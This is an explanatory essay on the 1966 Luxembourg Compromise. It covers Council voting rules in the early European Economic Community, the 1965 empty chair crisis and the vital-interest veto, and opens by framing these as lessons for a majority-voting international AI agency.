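# The Luxembourg Compromise and the veto for vital national interests, from the European Communities to proposals for an AI agency

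## How the European Economic Community was meant to vote

The Luxembourg Compromise is a four-paragraph statement on majority voting that the six members of the European Economic Community issued on 29 January 1966. It ended a seven-month French boycott of the Community's meetings. The statement amended no treaty, but for about two decades it in practice let any government veto a decision by declaring that a very important national interest was at stake. An international agency for artificial intelligence that decided by majority would face a similar difficulty, because the United States and China, the two leading states in the field, would have to accept that other members could outvote them.

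Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Community by signing the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* (1957), usually called the Treaty of Rome. They agreed to abolish customs duties among themselves, charge a single tariff on goods from outside, and run common policies for farming, transport and foreign trade. They left much of this for later. Walter Hallstein, a German law professor and the first president of the Commission, told British lawyers in his lecture *The Commission, a new factor in international life* (1965) that the treaty was an "outline-treaty" that contained only guiding principles in wide areas. The Commission was one of the two bodies that had to turn those principles into law.

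The governments jointly appointed the Commission's nine members for four years and could not give them instructions. The Commission's main power was to propose. The Council, made up of one minister from each government, took the final decision, but with few exceptions it could act only on a Commission proposal. What the Council adopted bound all six states, including any that had voted against it, and no national parliament had to approve it first. Some of its acts, called regulations, created rights and duties for citizens directly.

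### Majorities, unanimity and two kinds of veto

Article 148 of the treaty made a simple majority the default, with one vote for each state, so four of the six could decide. But the articles on the main policies required a stricter rule, which made the default less important.

One stricter rule was unanimity, under which a single vote against defeats a measure but an abstention does not. Deniau (1984), in *Voting in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities*, adds that absence does not count as abstention, so a government that wants to let a unanimous decision through without supporting it must be present or have another member represent it.

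The other was the qualified majority, in which larger states cast more votes than smaller ones and a measure needs well over half of the total. The smallest group of opponents that can stop such a measure is a blocking minority. Here an abstention hurts the proposal as much as a vote against, since only votes in favour count towards the threshold. (The European Union still uses qualified majorities, but from 2014 a double majority of states and citizens replaced the weighted votes, as the Robert Schuman Foundation's *List of the articles coming under qualified majority voting* explains.)

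Ministers can also decide by consensus, without a vote, when nobody objects strongly enough to call one. This looks like unanimity from outside, but the bargaining depends on which rule would apply if someone called a vote. Ministers can hold out if they have a veto, but have a reason to settle if the others could outvote them. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, call this the "shadow" of the vote and compare it to nuclear deterrence, which works when the weapons are never used. The number of votes ministers held is therefore a poor measure of whether majority voting was in force.

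Where the treaty requires unanimity, each state has a formal veto. It can vote no for any reason, and the measure then fails in law. A vital-interest veto arises where the treaty allows a majority vote, but a government declares that a very important national interest is at stake and the others refrain from outvoting it. This veto lasts only while the others refrain, or while enough of them to form a blocking minority refuse to support a vote against the protesting government. Deniau, borrowing a phrase from the jurist Benoit Cerexhe, calls the 1966 statement a kind of gentleman's agreement, since only a treaty amendment could have changed the voting rules. Nine days before the six governments issued the statement, Hallstein (1966), in *Speech by Professor Walter Hallstein*, told the European Parliament that imposing a procedure incompatible with the treaty amounted to amending it in substance,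 even if its text did not change.

### The arithmetic of the original rule

France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A Commission proposal needed twelve of these seventeen votes to pass, so a blocking minority needed six.

| States voting against | Votes against | Votes left in favour | Commission proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 13 | passes |
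| France and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | passes |
| France and Belgium, or France and the Netherlands | 6 | 11 | fails |
| France and Germany, or France and Italy | 8 | 9 | fails |
| Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg | 5 | 12 | passes |

France was thus less exposed to being outvoted than the phrase "majority voting" suggests. Like Germany and Italy, it could be outvoted only if it stood alone or had Luxembourg as its only ally. The smaller states were worse placed, because the three large ones together had exactly the twelve votes needed to pass a Commission proposal, even if all the others objected.

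Luxembourg's vote could never decide whether a Commission proposal passed. A proposal needed twelve votes, so Luxembourg's single vote would have been decisive only if the other states in favour had exactly eleven. This was impossible because each of the other five states had an even number of votes.

A second condition applied where the Council could act without a Commission proposal, for example when it fixed the salaries of commissioners and judges. The twelve votes then had to come from at least four states. France, Germany and Italy therefore could not decide by themselves, and the three small countries could block a decision together. The condition also gave Luxembourg some weight, as a possible fourth state beside the large three. It did not help France block a decision, because even if Luxembourg also voted no, the remaining four states had the twelve votes needed.

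Danescu, in *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, gives the same weights and threshold, and the 1965 *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* carried them over into the older coal and steel treaty. By the time Deniau wrote, the Community had ten members, France had ten votes out of 63, Belgium had five, and a proposal needed 45. Blocking a proposal took 19 votes, and France and Belgium together had 15. These later weights are easy to confuse with the original ones, and applying them to the 1960s overstates how much help France needed to block a proposal.

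### What moved to majority voting, and when

The six states gave themselves twelve years from 1958 to build the common market, in three stages of four years, and they tied many of the voting rules to this timetable. According to Golub and Ovádek, a few subjects came under qualified majority voting from the start, including rules against discrimination by nationality. Others were due to follow at the start of the second stage, on 1 January 1962, or the third, on 1 January 1966. The rights to set up a business and to sell services in another member state moved to qualified majority voting in 1962.

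The third stage extended majority voting to the subjects governments cared about most. Until the end of 1965 the Council needed unanimity to legislate on the common agricultural policy, free movements of capital, lay down common transport rules, and open or conclude trade agreements with outside countries. From 1 January 1966 a qualified majority would be enough. Van Middelaar (2008), in *Spanning the River*, identifies grain prices, trade accords and capital movements as the vital affairs among these. Grain prices mattered most to France, which had pressed its partners hard to bring farming into the common market and could lose what it had won if a majority set prices.

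Many decisions still required unanimity. Douglas Hurd, a British minister, later gave Parliament a list of twenty-eight provisions that required it (Hansard, 1982). They included the harmonisation of taxes, the general harmonisation of national laws, social security for migrant workers, the Community's own sources of revenue, association agreements and the admission of new members. The list also included Article 235, which let the Council act to pursue the Community's aims where the treaty had given it no specific power. Changing the treaty itself required all six states to ratify the change. Hallstein overstated the matter when he told his London audience that from 1966 the Council would take "virtually all" its decisions by majority. *The issue of majority voting* (Deschamps, 1997) is closer to the treaty in saying that more decisions moved to qualified majority, while the most important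 and controversial kept the formal veto.

### Why a majority could not rewrite a proposal

Unlike the other entries on Hurd's list, Article 149 applied even where the treaty allowed a majority vote. It required the Council to be unanimous to amend a Commission proposal.

Suppose the Commission proposed a grain price, and five governments wanted a higher one but France opposed the increase. The five had thirteen votes, enough to adopt the Commission's price but not to change it. They could accept the proposal, reject it, or persuade the Commission to amend it, which the Commission could do at any time before the Council acted. Twelve votes would then be enough to adopt the new price.

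Hallstein regarded Article 149 as the centre of the system. He observed that it had little practical significance where the Council needed unanimity anyway, and would take full effect only with majority voting. It gave the Commission bargaining power, since ministers who were not unanimous needed its consent to change a proposal. He also thought it protected whichever state was in the minority, because a majority of the Council could not impose a measure that would seriously damage that state's vital interests unless the Commission agreed.

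The protection worked against measures that other governments devised, but not against a harmful measure that came from the Commission itself. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, read the same article in that light. In *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle (9 September 1965)*, de Gaulle (1965) complained that governments would have to take or leave the Commission's texts "unless miraculously they were unanimous" on an amendment, and that commissioners answered to nobody and were in practice irremovable.

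### Hallstein and de Gaulle

Hallstein saw majority voting as the normal way for a political community to decide. Van Middelaar quotes him telling an American audience in April 1962 that unanimity had been a stumbling block in earlier experiments and that the Community kept it for exceptional cases. In London three years later, he compared the Treaty of Rome to the constitution of a federal state. He did not deny that states had vital interests, but he thought an independent Commission, obliged to act in the interest of the whole, would safeguard them better than a veto could.

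De Gaulle came to power in 1958, after the treaty had entered into force, and according to Deschamps he accepted it purely for economic reasons. He objected to majority rule partly because he doubted that states would obey it. On 5 September 1960, de Gaulle, in *Extracts from a press conference* (2016), said that only states had the right to command and the power to be obeyed, and that supranational agencies had technical value but would count for little once something serious went wrong. In *Conférence de presse de Charles de Gaulle (Paris, 15 mai 1962)*, de Gaulle (1962) asked whether there was a France, a Germany or a Luxembourg that would do what it thought bad for itself, on an important question, because others had ordered it to. He answered that no foreign majority could at present constrain nations that refused. He proposed organised cooperation instead, with regular meetings of heads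 of state or government whose decisions their ministers would carry out.

Hallstein and de Gaulle both accepted that a majority should not override a state's vital interests, but they disagreed about who should judge when that was happening. Hallstein gave the task to the Commission, while de Gaulle left it to each government. Some French politicians opposed de Gaulle's position. Five of his ministers resigned that May, and *European Unity Poll Likely*, a newspaper article from the same month, reports that one of them, the former prime minister Pierre Pflimlin, warned that Europe had no future under a permanent "law of unanimity".

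De Gaulle had also looked for practical ways around the treaty. Deschamps writes that in 1960 de Gaulle asked Alain Peyrefitte, a junior minister, to study how France might undermine or bypass supranational decision-making. The confidential memorandum leaked, and a Belgian newspaper printed it in February 1963. Van Middelaar concludes that each side knew the other's intentions from the start.

Article 8 made the move from the first stage to the second depend on a unanimous finding by the Council that the members had in essence met the first stage's objectives, so a single government could delay the move for up to two years by refusing. France used this power in January 1962, when it agreed to enter the second stage only after its partners had committed themselves on agriculture. The third stage, by contrast, would begin automatically on 1 January 1966, and France could postpone it only with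 a proposal from Hallstein's Commission and the agreement of all five partners.

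## The empty chair crisis, March 1965 to January 1966

The crisis began over how to fund the common agricultural policy. The policy promised farmers European prices, so selling their surpluses abroad at lower world prices incurred a loss. Until 1965 the governments covered this loss through national contributions, which suited France. *Negotiating the Common Agricultural Policy* (Huntley, 2022), which draws on German diplomatic records, reports that France paid in 25 per cent of the farm budget but received 85 per cent of the spending, because it exported so much outside the Community. The arrangement was due to expire at the end of June 1965, and in December 1964 the Council asked the Commission to propose a successor.

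### The package of March 1965

The Commission responded with three linked proposals. A Community fund would gradually take over the whole cost of farm support. Import duties on farm and industrial goods would go directly to the Community. The European Parliament, whose members were still delegates from the national parliaments, would gain a decisive say in how the Community spent the money.

The link had a constitutional reason, since national parliaments would lose control of revenue that no longer passed through national budgets. It was also a tactic. According to Huntley, the Commission expected France to accept stronger Community institutions in exchange for a farm settlement that would benefit it. The Commission also expected de Gaulle to avoid offending farmers before the presidential election in December.

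The budget procedure was the boldest part of the Commission's proposals. As van Middelaar explains, the Parliament could amend the budget by simple majority, and the Council would need five of the six governments to overturn an amendment that the Commission supported. Two governments, even Belgium and Luxembourg, could therefore save an amendment that the other four opposed. The new revenue would also eventually far exceed planned spending, and only the Commission could propose how to use the surplus.

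Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, later told the National Assembly that the Parliament's new powers were largely apparent rather than real, and that the Commission would become the arbiter between Parliament and Council. He added that no government had accepted either the surplus revenue or the proposed mechanism (CVCE, *Déclaration de Maurice Couve de Murville devant l'Assemblée nationale (20 octobre 1965)*). If he was right, France was less isolated on the substance than the later five-to-one split suggests.

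Hallstein made matters worse by presenting the plan to the European Parliament on 24 March, before the governments had received it. He had just visited Washington, where he stayed in the house reserved for heads of state and was rumoured to have called himself a kind of prime minister of Europe. On 14 April de Gaulle told his cabinet that the Commission was a spider trying to trap France in its net. Moravcsik, an American political scientist, quotes the remark in *De Gaulle Between Grain and Grandeur* (2000).

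### The Council of 28 to 30 June

France came to the June Council wanting only a farm finance regulation that would last until 1970. Italy, West Germany and the Netherlands insisted on discussing all three parts. Their parliaments were pressing them to strengthen the European Parliament, and none of the three governments wanted to give France its farm money without getting something in return, two and a half years after de Gaulle had vetoed British membership. Italy had also done badly out of the previous farm deal. Belgium and Luxembourg sought a compromise.

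French and German officials thought they had narrowed the gap beforehand. Huntley describes a bilateral understanding under which Bonn would limit the Parliament's new powers and delay the transfer of revenue, while Paris would not press for a final settlement in June and might accept a one-year arrangement. But Bajon, drawing on French and German archives, concludes in *De Gaulle finds his “Master”* that the two negotiators misunderstood each other and misreported the result to their governments. That would explain why each side later felt the other had broken its word.

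Couve chaired the meeting because France held the Council presidency. On the last evening he proposed limiting the discussion to how to share the cost of farm support, but only Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, supported him. Gerhard Schröder, the West German foreign minister, replied that his parliament had voted unanimously that afternoon to back the European Parliament, and that 1 July was an arbitrary date. The Italians turned down a French financial offer. A new text from the Commission might have helped, since the ministers needed unanimity to amend the old one, but Hallstein defended his package.

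By custom, the chair would have stopped the clock at midnight and continued the meeting. Couve closed it instead, and at two in the morning he told the press that a serious crisis had broken out. In January 1962 the ministers had negotiated for almost two weeks past a similar deadline and reached agreement. Couve later explained that everyone had wanted an agreement in 1962 because France could hold up the second stage of the common market. In 1965 France no longer had that leverage and needed another way to put pressure on its partners.

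### What the boycott stopped and what went on

De Gaulle told his ministers on 1 July that France's chair would stay empty and that any session held without France would be invalid. Van Middelaar dates the recall of France's representatives to 6 July, but Danescu writes that the permanent representative, France's ambassador to the Community, left on 1 July.

The boycott was partial. France refused to discuss anything new, including farm finance, but kept managing current business on terms the Six had already agreed. Italy, which had taken over the presidency, ignored a French request to cancel the July session of the Council. On 13 July the Five met as the Council, despite Belgian and Luxembourg doubts, and declared their meeting valid. They argued that France was the one in breach of the treaty, which obliged every government to send a representative.

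The Five took only minor decisions in the months that followed, and France approved these in writing. Routine business could therefore continue without France conceding that a meeting of five ministers counted as a Council. In November Couve was still calling their meetings a "pseudo-Council".

The Five could legally have gone further, since they had enough votes for a qualified majority. Bajon reports that lawyers for the German government and the Commission thought the Five could still take both majority and unanimous decisions despite France's deliberate absence. Their view on unanimous decisions was the more daring, because absence does not normally count as abstention. The German government's political advisers, however, saw no alternative to a Community that included France.

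On 22 July the Commission proposed new farm finance terms close to what France had wanted in June. France refused to negotiate on them, and the dispute was now openly about something other than farm finance.

### The French demand and the pledge of the Five

France had begun the boycott without stating its terms. At his press conference on 9 September, de Gaulle gave two reasons for opposing the majority votes due to begin in January: France's gains in farming could be "placed at stake again at any moment", and the French constitution, which reserves sovereignty to the French people, made no exception for decisions taken in Brussels. He thought the Community might resume work one day, after a delay nobody could predict.

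On 20 October, Couve told the National Assembly that farm finance was no longer enough and that a general revision (*révision d'ensemble*) was necessary. Van Middelaar takes this to mean a revision of the founding treaty, but Couve spoke more loosely of defining normal conditions for cooperation among the Six. De Gaulle had already said privately on 15 September that he would prefer a collective statement by the governments, without signatures or ratification.

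Couve wanted the Six to settle the Commission's role and majority voting before they returned to farm finance. In December 1964, just after the Council had agreed on grain prices, the German government had asked that no later majority vote reopen the result. This precedent was awkward for Bonn, and Couve asked how France could accept that a majority might reopen French gains.

The Five replied at their Council of 25 and 26 October. In public they said that any solution had to respect the treaties and the institutions, and they invited France to a special Council meeting without the Commission. They also signed a secret declaration that the treaty was not to be changed. Each government kept a copy, and they showed the text to the French.

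The declaration gave the Five no new legal power, since any one of them could already block a treaty amendment. It mattered because de Gaulle had hoped to deal with his partners separately, and each had now promised the others not to accept a treaty change in return for a private settlement with Paris.

The pledge left room for an understanding outside the treaty. Bajon shows that on 13 September Schröder told the American ambassador he could imagine a gentlemen's agreement on applying the majority rules, because it was unrealistic to bind sovereign states against their will. So by mid-September the French president and his main opponent were both privately thinking of an informal text on voting.

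The Five were less united on farm finance and made no offer to France. Schröder told German members of parliament that his four partners had wanted to prepare one, while he wanted to settle the political dispute first.

### The farmers and the December election

At the end of October, France's largest farmers' federation, with five million members, called for a vote against de Gaulle. Farmers made up about a fifth of the electorate and feared losing their subsidies if the Community collapsed. Business leaders also wanted a quick settlement. If the boycott was part of de Gaulle's election campaign, as the German ambassador in Paris had told Bonn, it did not have the intended effect.

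De Gaulle declared his candidacy only a month before the vote and expected to win outright. In the first round, on 5 December, he took 44 per cent. Jean Lecanuet, a little-known centrist who campaigned for a more supranational Europe, won 15 per cent. De Gaulle won the runoff with just over 55 per cent against the socialist François Mitterrand, who presented himself as the candidate of Europe. Between the two rounds, de Gaulle signalled that France would accept the Five's invitation.

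Van Middelaar concludes that de Gaulle now knew a majority of the French did not support his European policy. The first-round result is weak evidence for that, because there were six candidates and people were voting on more than Europe. De Gaulle had also said in September that he was willing to talk, but he accepted an invitation open since October only after the first round, which suggests that the vote influenced him. It probably did more to bring him to the talks than to change his demands, since at the first meeting, in Luxembourg on 17 and 18 January, Couve still insisted on a guarantee that no majority would override a vital national interest.

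### What did de Gaulle want?

The older explanation is that de Gaulle wanted to protect French sovereignty and used a quarrel over farm finance to stop majority voting. Moravcsik argues that de Gaulle's motive was commercial, because he feared that a majority would undo what France had won for its farmers.

There is good evidence that farm finance was not the real obstacle. Couve recalled in 1988 that he had discussed with de Gaulle, a month before the June Council, how to profit from the coming collision, and had then returned to Brussels and "burnt the bridges". On 28 July de Gaulle told Alain Peyrefitte, his information minister, that the failure over farm finance was an unexpected pretext. Huntley quotes de Gaulle telling Peyrefitte in 1964 that the majority vote had to be destroyed "above all else". Couve was speaking more than twenty years after the events, and Peyrefitte published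 his notes only in the 1990s. But France's refusal to negotiate on the July proposals is documented, and it makes little sense if France only wanted the money.

Couve said publicly that France would have asked for nothing more if the June talks had succeeded, and that their failure had shown France needed safeguards. His later account undercuts the first claim.

Moravcsik concedes that de Gaulle provoked the crisis deliberately when a farm settlement was within reach. He also cites an internal French study of January 1965 that found majority voting was unlikely to harm any vital French interest. His argument is about why de Gaulle cared so much about voting. In private, de Gaulle repeatedly said he wanted to control decisions on farm finance, world tariff negotiations, and any free trade area with other European countries. He predicted that within a year German politicians would use a majority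 vote to call the farm policy into question.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 1957, before de Gaulle returned to power, French foreign ministry officials were already studying how to keep unanimity after 1966. During the boycott he never threatened to leave the customs union, as he might have done if destroying supranational institutions had been his only aim. Moravcsik also looked for documents to support the common view that de Gaulle was retaliating for Bonn's closeness to Washington on nuclear weapons, and found none.

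The Commission's control over proposals gave France some protection against the feared harm to its farming, which may explain the calm tone of the January study. The March package must have reduced de Gaulle's trust in the Commission. But it cannot fully explain his opposition to majority voting, because he was already talking of destroying the majority vote in 1964.

Moravcsik's use of evidence has drawn sharp criticism. Vanke (2000), in *Reconstructing De Gaulle*, argues that economic aims were part of de Gaulle's geopolitical ones, because French industry could not keep up with West Germany's if it had to support French farming alone, and France would then lose its leading position. He also finds errors and omissions in Moravcsik's treatment of the 1963 veto on Britain. Moravcsik's account of the September 1965 press conference has a similar problem. Moravcsik writes that geopolitical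 concerns were secondary, if de Gaulle mentioned them at all, but de Gaulle spoke at length about stateless technocrats, federation and the French constitution.

Milward (2000), in *A Comment on the Article by Andrew Moravcsik*, rejects parts of the commercial argument but accepts it for the empty chair crisis. He argues that France was ready to break the Community's supranational structure if it got no final farm agreement. The French refusal in July is also hard to reconcile with this view. Ludlow (1999), in *Challenging French leadership in Europe*, traces the crisis to a clash over the Community's programme and, more fundamentally, over who should lead the Community. This explains the resistance of Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in June better than it explains France's demands in October.

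Milward and Moravcsik also disagreed about how much support Moravcsik's interpretation had among scholars. Milward wrote in 2000 that scholars of de Gaulle's foreign policy had rejected it almost unanimously. Moravcsik later wrote in *The New Revisionism* that most scholars of de Gaulle's European policy agreed with him.

In a reply to his critics, Moravcsik called commercial interests a "predominant and sufficient" motive for de Gaulle's European policy as a whole. His original article argued more cautiously that the public and private statements of 1965 showed a sufficient motive but not necessarily a predominant one. The cautious version fits the documents better. De Gaulle wanted protection against future votes, farming was what he most feared losing, and a veto on essential questions also suited his beliefs about the state. He did not have to choose between these reasons, and no one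 can rank them with confidence from the surviving statements.

### German mistakes and German recovery

Huntley attributes much of France's success to poor German bargaining. He collects statements by French and German politicians, sorts them into candid remarks, deceptive reassurances and threats, and checks which ones achieved their purpose. By his count, German politicians fully achieved none of their stated aims, while several French threats worked.

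His main example is the grain price. In 1963 Ludwig Erhard, soon to become chancellor, promised farmers in his party that he would take no decision without them or against them. The agriculture ministry and the farmers' association defended high German prices, while the foreign ministry hoped to exchange a price cut for French concessions elsewhere. Rolf Lahr, a senior foreign ministry official, called consent to a common price Germany's last trump card. In 1964 de Gaulle told Lahr that France was in no hurry. That October France threatened to stop taking part in the Community, and in December Germany agreed to the common price, giving up its strongest leverage before the talks on farm finance began.

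Huntley sees the same sequence of reassurance and ultimatum in June 1965. Huntley's case is weaker there, because the archives Bajon consulted suggest a genuine misunderstanding. The scoring also depends on which statements Huntley included.

Bajon agrees that Germany handled the months before July badly, with ministries working against each other and Erhard pursuing a plan for political union that no other government seriously wanted. He argues that Schröder then took control. In late September Schröder sent the other governments a German position that they had to respond to. In December he stopped an Italian attempt to gather the Five's foreign ministers informally in Paris, without the Commission.

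Huntley calls the January settlement broadly a victory for de Gaulle, while Bajon thinks it came closer to what Schröder wanted. They judge the settlement against different German aims. Huntley assumes that Germany wanted a more supranational Community, but Bajon shows that Schröder privately thought it natural for the Council to decide unanimously, and defended the treaty chiefly to prevent French dominance. If Bajon is right, Schröder gave up little by making an informal concession on voting.

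### What a lasting break would have cost

De Gaulle believed that Germany could not do without the common market and would give in. German officials knew they were vulnerable, because their industry needed the export market and membership helped secure West Germany's standing among the Western democracies. Lahr said in 1964 that de Gaulle was counting on his partners' greater zeal for Europe, and that whoever loves more is at a disadvantage. Belgium and Luxembourg also worried that Germany would dominate a Community without France.

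France had as much to lose. Couve told the National Assembly that the new grain prices would encourage French farmers to grow more wheat and barley, creating surpluses that France would have to sell at world prices. Without the common fund, it would bear the cost of those sales alone. De Gaulle had said in 1963 that France had lived for centuries without the common market and could do so again, but during the boycott he quietly reassured his partners that France would not leave.

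Staying away became riskier for France on 1 January 1966, when majority voting on farm policy came into force and the Five had the votes to use it. France was refusing to take part in adopting the Community's 1966 budget, and the Five began preparing to adopt it without France. Bajon considers this the most dangerous moment of the crisis. Schröder let Paris know that if the obstruction continued, the Five would also settle farm finance and their position in the Kennedy Round of world tariff negotiations. A French presidential note of 14 January recorded the view in Bonn that it would be easy to make France look solely responsible for the disaster.

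France had been holding up the Kennedy Round to put pressure on German industry. On 28 January the American government told Bonn that it would negotiate with the Commission even if only five of the six governments gave the Commission its instructions, which removed much of that pressure.

By then the French and German governments were both looking for a way to end the crisis. Before the second Luxembourg meeting, which opened that day, Couve secretly sent a diplomat to tell the Germans that France wanted to avoid a "war of religion" over the treaty. Heinrich Krone, a cabinet colleague of Schröder's, wrote in his diary that ministers had to restrain Schröder from pushing the negotiations to extremes.

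## What the six governments agreed in January 1966

The ministers met in Luxembourg's town hall on 17 and 18 January and again on 28 and 29 January. Pierre Werner, Luxembourg's prime minister and foreign minister, chaired the meetings. The Commission did not attend, as the Five had offered in October. Couve raised two subjects, majority voting and the Commission's conduct.

### The first meeting

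Pescatore (1966), the senior official in Luxembourg's foreign ministry, recorded the first meeting in detail in *Deliberations of the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council*. By his account, Couve began by attacking as wishful thinking the idea that an independent Commission would protect whichever state was in the minority. Couve argued that the Commission took its own decisions by majority, and that this majority usually matched the one in the Council.

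Couve thought the Six could remedy the problem either by amending the treaty or by agreeing politically not to use its voting rules. He accepted that some of the other parliaments would refuse an amendment, so he asked for a political agreement. Under his formula the Council would "not avail itself" of majority voting "if one of the Member States so requests".

This went further than a vital-interest veto, since a government would not have had to mention any interest. Emilio Colombo, the Italian finance minister, objected that one state's subjective declaration could then block even a minor matter, and that the formula would change the treaty without the consent of the parliaments. The European Commission's *Note on the first meeting of the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council* (1966) gives a milder version of the French position, in which France would accept majority voting where it had applied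 before 1966 but wanted a "political right of veto" elsewhere until the Six had a common policy on the subject.

Colombo offered two narrower guarantees. The Council would still need unanimity to amend decisions it had taken unanimously before 1966, and to take decisions it should have taken by then but had not. The second guarantee met little resistance. Schröder and Joseph Luns, the Dutch foreign minister, thought the first would be very hard to apply. Couve thought the first guarantee went without saying, because a majority that undid a unanimous decision would destroy trust among the Six.

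Spaak added a procedure for everything else. If a Commission proposal affected a vital interest of one or two states, the Council would consider it in up to three readings. Between readings, ministers and the Commission would exchange possible compromises, according to La Libre Belgique's *The Six to meet again on 28 and 29 January* (1966). If the third reading also failed, the Council would vote. The German delegation found this complicated, but none of the Five opposed it in principle. Couve rejected it because it still ended in a majority vote.

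Two days later Spaak defended his approach before the European Parliament (Spaak, 1966, *Address given by Paul-Henri Spaak to the European Parliament*). He said that the Community would not last long if one country were routinely in the minority on its vital interests, and that the treaty's drafters had expected to settle important questions unanimously. But he was unwilling to have to tell his own parliament that he and five colleagues had revised a treaty it had approved. He also thought French fears for the farm policy were imaginary, because a majority could undo the policy only if the Commission proposed to destroy its own work.

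At the first meeting, Couve proposed a timetable under which France would at first return to Brussels only to discuss farm finance and the customs tariff. The Six would have to agree on voting by 1 February and appoint a new Commission in April. The Five had expected normal work to resume once the two political questions were settled. They declined to adopt the timetable, and the ministers adjourned for ten days.

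### The demands about the Commission

Couve had also brought a ten-point memorandum about the Commission, soon known as the decalogue. France wanted the Commission to consult governments before it adopted important proposals, and to show proposals to the Council before the European Parliament or the public saw them. Other points concerned the Commission's spending, its information service, its dealings with foreign states and international organisations, and the ceremony at which ambassadors presented their credentials to Hallstein. France also wanted commissioners to show "reasonable neutrality" when they spoke about governments' policies.

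The demand for consultation mattered most for voting because a government that could stop a proposal at the drafting stage would not need a veto later. Die Welt's *Compromise in Luxembourg* (1966) called this a possible "pre-veto". In the final text, the governments agreed only that it was "desirable" for the Commission to contact them, and that this must not compromise its right to propose laws.

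The ministers reduced the ten points to seven. They dropped one on the powers that the Council delegated to the Commission and another on the use of directives. They also left the demand for neutrality out of the written code, though the Council's president was to tell Hallstein that governments would welcome "appropriate reticence". Ambassadors would in future present their credentials to the presidents of the Council and the Commission together.

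The governments could not impose these points on the Commission, because Article 162 of the treaty required the Council and the Commission to settle their methods of cooperation by common accord. Couve had described the Commission as an institution in the service of the governments, and Schröder had answered that it was not. *More than ‘honest brokers’* (Deschamps, 2006) concludes that the seven points nevertheless limited the Commission's right of initiative by binding the Commission more closely to the Council. The wording reserved that right, so any limit had to come from how the Commission behaved afterwards.

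### How the ministers reached a text

At the second meeting Couve gave up his formula. According to *Note from the European Commission concerning the Luxembourg Extraordinary Council* (Noël 1966), Couve now suggested a joint declaration that the Six would aim for a unanimous decision whenever a state's vital interest was involved, and would deal with any problem in a particular case when it arose. Luns and Spaak asked what France would do in such a case. Couve replied that unanimity seemed the only conceivable solution. Émile Noël, the Commission's most senior official, had this account second-hand because the Commission was not in the room, but the final text follows the exchange closely. Its first paragraph resembles the declaration Couve proposed, and its second resembles his answer.

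Luns and Spaak then got the Five to agree that the search for unanimity could not go on beyond a reasonable period, even where a very important interest was at stake, and that the treaty's majority rule would apply after that. The ministers then had to choose between hiding the disagreement behind vague wording and stating it openly. Spaak preferred to state it, partly because he thought the question was academic, since he doubted that one country would ever stand alone on an important issue. He let Luns make the proposal because the Dutch had been much harder on France than he had, and some of the Five distrusted him as too conciliatory.

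Werner's delegation kept a single working document and revised it as the ministers agreed on wording. Danescu, citing Werner's memoirs, reports that the changes came through two pairs of ministers, Schröder with Luns and Colombo with Spaak.

### The four paragraphs

The official English text appears in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament.

All six governments accepted the first paragraph. It applies to decisions that the Council may take by majority on a proposal from the Commission, not to matters where the treaty already required unanimity. Where "very important interests of one or more partners" are at stake, the ministers "will endeavour, within a reasonable time", to find solutions that all of them can adopt, while respecting one another's interests and those of the Community. The paragraph commits the ministers to try, but it does not oblige them to succeed, and it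 does not rule out a vote.

The second paragraph states only France's view. The French delegation "considers that" where such interests are at stake, discussion must continue "until unanimous agreement is reached". The paragraph is not limited to French interests, so this would give every participant a veto, though the text does not use the word. Van Middelaar notes that France had wanted to add a warning about avoiding serious difficulties but dropped it.

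In the third paragraph, all six governments "note that there is a divergence of views" about what to do if they fail to reach complete agreement. The text gives France's position, which was to go on talking, but not the Five's. Readers have to infer from "a reasonable time" and from the treaty itself that the Five meant to vote.

The fourth paragraph let France return. The six governments considered that their disagreement did not prevent the Community's work from resuming "in accordance with the normal procedure". According to Die Welt, this meant Council sessions in Brussels with the Commission present. Pescatore later read the phrase as a French admission that the boycott had not been normal. Van Middelaar finds that too moralistic and reads it as an acknowledgment that the Community had continued to exist while France was away. The newspaper's explanation needs the fewest assumptions.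 It also shows what the Five had gained since the first meeting, when Couve had wanted a return in stages.

Work could resume because neither side had to surrender its position. The ministers of the Five could tell their parliaments that the treaty was intact, and France had put its partners on notice. France also received something more definite. In a separate statement, all six said they intended to adopt a list of farm decisions by common consent. The list covered farm finance, the market rules for fruit and vegetables, sugar, and oils and fats, and common prices for milk, beef and veal, rice, sugar, olive oil and oilseeds. This was Colombo's offer on overdue decisions. On these subjects France obtained from all six governments the unanimity that only France itself had demanded in the second paragraph. (The British text dates the discussion of the list to 19 January, when the ministers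 were not meeting. Die Welt reports it as part of the final settlement, so 29 January is more likely.)

### What the text left open

The four paragraphs do not define a very important interest or specify who decides whether one is at stake. Danescu observes that this left the judgment to the state concerned, with no procedure for arbitration. At a press conference on 21 February, de Gaulle likewise said that each government had to determine whether a common action was compatible with its country's essential interests. The Five had not agreed to that. Colombo had objected to such a declaration in January, and the text does not prevent other ministers from disputing one.

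A list of protected subjects would have reduced the uncertainty, but Couve told the first meeting that he did not think it feasible to name the cases where majority voting should be ruled out. Van Middelaar defends the lack of a list, saying that what counts as an important interest is a political question that ministers have to argue out each time.

The text also does not define how long a reasonable time is. Spaak's three readings would have given it a measurable end, though they had no fixed dates. Without them, an objecting government could always dispute the others' claim that the time had run out.

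The text does not require a government to give reasons, in public or to the other ministers. It also does not specify whether the proposal itself must threaten the interest, or whether a government may block one measure to gain something on another. The Council faced that question in 1982, when it outvoted Britain on farm prices.

The ministers also knowingly left open, in the third paragraph, what happens when talks fail. They could have written rules on the other points without settling this, but those rules would have mattered far more to France than to the Five. A government that exaggerates its interest can defeat a measure if talks can end only in unanimity, but can only delay it if they end in a vote.

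### One grain price, two readings

Suppose the Commission proposes to cut the common wheat price by 5 per cent in spring 1967, and the existing price stays in force until the Council replaces it. Wheat is a useful example because the farm list left out grain, for which the Council had already agreed common prices in 1964. France objects that the cut would ruin many of its farmers, but the other five governments support it.

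At first, both readings lead to the same behaviour. The ministers accept that France has a very important interest at stake, put off the vote and look for a compromise. The Commission might reduce the cut to 2 per cent or add compensation for small farms. If France accepts, the Council adopts the amended proposal without having to settle which reading is correct.

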